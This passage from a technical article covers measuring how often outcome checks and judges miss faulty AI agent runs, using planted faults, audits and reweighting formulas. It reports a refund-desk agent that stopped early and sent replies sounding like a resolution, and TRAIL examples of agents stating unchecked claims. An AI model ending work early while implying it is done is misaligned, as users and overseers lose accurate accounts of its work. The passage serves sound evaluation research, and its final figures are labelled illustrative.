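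Chen, Gopinath, Just and colleagues (2020) dispute that comparison in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They argue that researchers should not hold suite size fixed, because sampling random suites of a set size is unrealistic. Developers usually add a test for a purpose, such as covering another use of the program, so a suite grows as it becomes more thorough.

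This dispute matters less for agents, because a benchmark usually grades each run with a single check. A bigger problem is that some real bugs have no matching mutant and most mutants behave unlike any particular bug. Even a strong correlation would show only that suites with higher scores tend to detect more bugs. A suite that kills 80% of mutants might not detect 80% of bugs, so the correlation is not enough to estimate a miss rate. The choice of mutation tool also affects the result. In *On Comparing Mutation Testing Tools through Learning based Mutant Selection*, one tool revealed about 90% of a set of real Java bugs and two others about 74% and 73%, though the leading tool also produced the most mutants.

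### Sixty runs by a real agent

The most direct evidence on agents comes from the refund desk, where Mohammadi planted no faults and had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 cases. The eight rules and a check of the outcome flagged 13 runs. In all 13, the agent stopped early when it should have passed the case to a human. These runs included all ten cases in which the customer had already received a refund, and the other three involved an order that belonged to someone else.

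Mohammadi then gave all 60 runs to the two 14B judges:

| Runs | Step judge flagged | Reply-only judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 13 early stops | 6 (46%) | 11 (85%) |
| 47 other runs | 4 (9%) | 18 (38%) |

The step judge did much worse on the real early stops than on the planted ones, where it had caught 44 of 50 (88%). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even though the real sample is only 13 runs, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (19% to 75% for the real stops and 76% to 95% for the planted ones).

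The planted faults differed from the real ones that the step judge missed. The injector ended each run before any refund or escalation and made the agent reply that it was still looking into the matter, which openly shows that the work is unfinished. In the seven real runs that the judge missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution, a kind of early stop that the injector never produces.

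The reply-only judge caught more of the real early stops, but these runs have no clean parents to compare them with. The judge had also flagged many clean runs in which the customer had already received a refund, so some of its 11 flags on the real early stops may reflect the type of case rather than the fault.

Real agents may fail in ways other than stopping early. The rules can't detect a wrong lookup or an unsupported promise, so more of the 60 runs could be faulty than were counted. The same model acted as agent and judge, and the results might differ with other models.

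These runs also give a rough miss rate for an end-state check. Ten of the 13 early stops led to the wrong outcome, so a perfect end-state check would miss the other three, or 23%, compared with 58% of the planted faults. But the other 47 runs include the 17 escalations discussed earlier, which lacked an eligibility check. If the procedure requires that check, those runs are silent faults, and the miss rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%. The reading of one ambiguous line in the procedure therefore changes the miss rate here more than the choice between planted and real faults does.

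### Where to find realistic faults

A tester can make planted faults more realistic by copying errors that agents have actually made. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, published 148 trajectories from research and coding agents. Annotators with experience in debugging software marked 841 errors in them, an average of 5.7 per trajectory, and assigned each to a category. Some categories resemble the operators used at the refund desk, while others suggest new ones:

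| TRAIL category | Example | Closest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection error | The agent plans to call a search agent, but its code only prints the task | Wrong tool |
| Tool output misinterpretation | The agent misreads what a tool returned | Ignored observation |
| Language-only hallucination | The agent states what a variable contains without checking | Unsupported claim |
| Context handling failure | The agent prints a tool's entire output despite a 500-character limit in its instructions | None yet |
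| Resource abuse | The agent repeats the same tool call | None needed if it is only waste |

TRAIL is a good source of fault types, but its frequencies are a poor guide to how often those faults occur in real runs. For the coding tasks, Deshpande and colleagues added output limits and instructions to explore, partly to provoke errors. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 353 of the 841 errors (42%), and many of these had little impact. The figures are also counts of errors rather than runs, so one bad run can contribute many errors.

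The labels have problems too. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found that annotators had marked related errors in inconsistent places and that some of their explanations contradicted the text they had marked. Some categories, such as "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance", overlap. Testers who borrow these categories should therefore define them more narrowly and label their own agent's runs.

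Sanayei and colleagues tested their verifier, Sauron, on both planted and real errors. They based 12 of their 13 types of planted fault on a published taxonomy of agent failures, and took the real errors from TRAIL. Sauron outperformed another verifier, Gandalf, on both. This is some evidence that planted faults can show which of two verifiers is better, but it doesn't show that either verifier detects planted and real errors at the same rate.

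### Reweighting the score

Suppose that each corrupted run has one main fault. Let wᵢ be the share of real corrupted runs whose fault is of type i, and kᵢ the check's kill rate on planted faults of that type. The probability that a corrupted run passes is the sum, over all types, of the probability that the fault is of that type times the probability that the check then passes the run:

P(pass | corrupted) = Σ P(type i | corrupted) × P(pass | type i)

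If the check detects real faults of each type as often as planted ones, the last term is 1 − kᵢ. Therefore

miss rate = Σ wᵢ(1 − kᵢ) = 1 − Σ wᵢkᵢ.

For example, suppose a check kills 90% of wrong refund amounts, 40% of skipped eligibility checks and 5% of invented promises. Its overall score depends on how common each fault is:

| Wrong amounts | Skipped checks | Invented promises | Reweighted score | Miss rate |
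|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | 0.45 | 55% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.715 | 28.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.24 | 76% |

The second score, for instance, is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.715. The check is the same in every row, but its miss rate ranges from 28.5% to 76%. A published mutation score is therefore hard to apply to another agent unless the researchers also report the kill rate for each type of fault.

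The weights have to describe all corrupted runs, including those that failed the check. An audit of passing runs alone undercounts the faults that the check catches well. With the weights in the second row, wrong amounts make up 70% of corrupted runs but only about 25% of those that pass. A tester who took the weights from passing runs would calculate a miss rate of 59% instead of 28.5%.

Dividing each share by 1 − kᵢ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 corrects for this. But if the check catches nearly every fault of some type, the correction multiplies a few audited runs by a large number. Auditing some failing runs as well is more reliable.

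Reweighting corrects the proportions, but it can't correct for planted faults that are easier to detect than real ones. In Mohammadi's 60 runs, for example, every fault that the rules could identify was an early stop, so early stops get a weight of 1. The step judge missed six of the 50 planted early stops, so the formula predicts that it will miss 12% of these faulty runs. The judge actually missed seven of 13, or 54%.

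Real runs can also contain several faults, as most TRAIL trajectories probably do. If a run includes a skipped eligibility check and an invented promise, and the outcome check detects each independently, the run passes with probability 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%. If the tester classified the run only as an invented promise, the estimate would be 95%. The tester should plant faults that often occur together in the same run and treat each common combination as a separate type.

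### A protocol

A tester could estimate the miss rate of an outcome check in nine steps:

1. **Write the specification.** List the steps the agent must take, the order in which it must take them, and the steps it may replace. Settle unclear cases now, such as whether the agent must check eligibility before it escalates.
2. **Collect clean runs.** Use the agent under test, not just a script, and include every common type of case. Have someone read each run against the specification and keep only those without a fault.
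3. **Plant faults.** Put one fault in each copy, based on mistakes the agent has made. Record its type and location, whether the outcome should survive, and whether the fault changes anything the check reads.
4. **Replay the edited runs.** Execute the tool calls in a fresh environment so that the observations are genuine. Update the final reply if the edit changes what the agent did.
5. **Label the survivors.** Separate real faults from harmless edits and repaired errors without looking at the check's verdicts, and include a sample of the killed mutants.
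6. **Score in pairs.** Run the check on each faulty run and its clean parent. Report both flag rates for each type of fault, as well as the difference.
7. **Audit a random sample of real passes.** This gives the corrupt-pass share. Audit a random sample of failures too, and label both samples by the same specification.
8. **Reweight.** Use the audited runs to estimate how common each type of fault is, then apply the formula.
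9. **Report intervals.** Give the number of runs behind every rate, and publish the specification with the results.

The formula uses the kill rate, not paired discrimination, because a check that rejects a corrupted run for the wrong reason still stops it. But a check that rejected every run would have a miss rate of zero, so the tester must also publish the flag rate on clean parents.

The audit in step 7 estimates how many corrupted runs passed and how many failed, so it also gives the miss rate directly. This raises the question of why to plant faults at all.

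Planting faults helps because serious faults can be rare. If a fault occurs in one run in 1,000, a random sample of 500 runs has a 61% chance of containing none, but a tester can plant 200. Deshpande and colleagues suggest editing existing trajectories to study rare but severe failures. Planted faults also have exact labels, and a developer can reuse them each time the check changes. When the estimate from planted faults disagrees with the estimate from audited real runs, the latter is usually the better guide to the real miss rate, provided that the auditors can recognise corrupted runs.

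### How many runs to collect

Start with the false-alarm rate. If a check's true false-alarm rate is a, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent clean runs is (1 − a)ⁿ. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is the value of a at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

With 100 clean runs, this gives the 3.6% limit from the refund desk. Lowering it to 1% takes about 370 runs with no false alarms. Some researchers use a one-sided 95% limit instead, which needs only about 300 runs.

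Kill rates need fairly large samples too. If a check kills 40% of 50 mutants of one type, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. With 200 mutants, it is about 7. If 14% of 200 audited passes are corrupted, the margin of error on the corrupt-pass share is about 5 points, and halving it takes 800 passes.

These figures assume the runs are independent. Fifty mutants built from the same four sentences provide much less information than fifty with different wording.

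The uncertainty in a reweighted miss rate comes from both the kill rates and the weights. If the tester plants nᵢ faults of type i and the audit finds N corrupted runs, its variance is approximately

Σ wᵢ²kᵢ(1 − kᵢ)/nᵢ + [Σ wᵢkᵢ² − (Σ wᵢkᵢ)²]/N.

The first term comes from the kill rates and the second from the weights. With 200 mutants of each type and 100 corrupted runs in the audit, the miss rate of 28.5% above has a margin of error of about 6.6 points. Doubling the number of mutants reduces this only to 6.2, while doubling the number of corrupted runs instead reduces it to 5.2. Planting faults usually takes less work than reading real runs, but beyond a certain number, more mutants barely improve the estimate.

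### Sample results

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. A tester plants 600 faults and audits a random 500 of an agent's 1,000 real runs. Of the 420 audited runs that passed, 60 are corrupted, as are 40 of the 80 that failed. By type of fault, the results are:

| Fault (illustrative) | Planted faults killed | Real corrupted runs | Real corrupted runs rejected |
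|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund amount | 180 of 200 (90%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Skipped eligibility check | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Invented promise | 10 of 200 (5%) | 30 | 2 (7%) |
| All | 270 of 600 (45%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

Reweighting gives a miss rate of 46%, but the audit gives 60%. Most of the gap comes from wrong refund amounts, which the check caught much more often when the tester had planted them than when they occurred in real runs. The tester should read the 20 real cases that the check missed and plant more faults like them. These might include refunds of the right amount in the wrong currency.

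In the summary below, the miss rate with equal weights has the narrowest interval of the three. That interval reflects only how precisely the tester measured the kill rates on the planted faults. It doesn't cover the error from using the wrong proportions or from planting faults that are too easy to detect.

| Measure (illustrative) | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clean parents rejected | 0 of 370 | 0% to 1% |
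| Miss rate, equal weights | 55% | 52% to 58% |
| Miss rate, reweighted | 46% | 38% to 53% |
| Miss rate, from the audit | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| Corrupt-pass share, from the audit | 14% | 11% to 18% |
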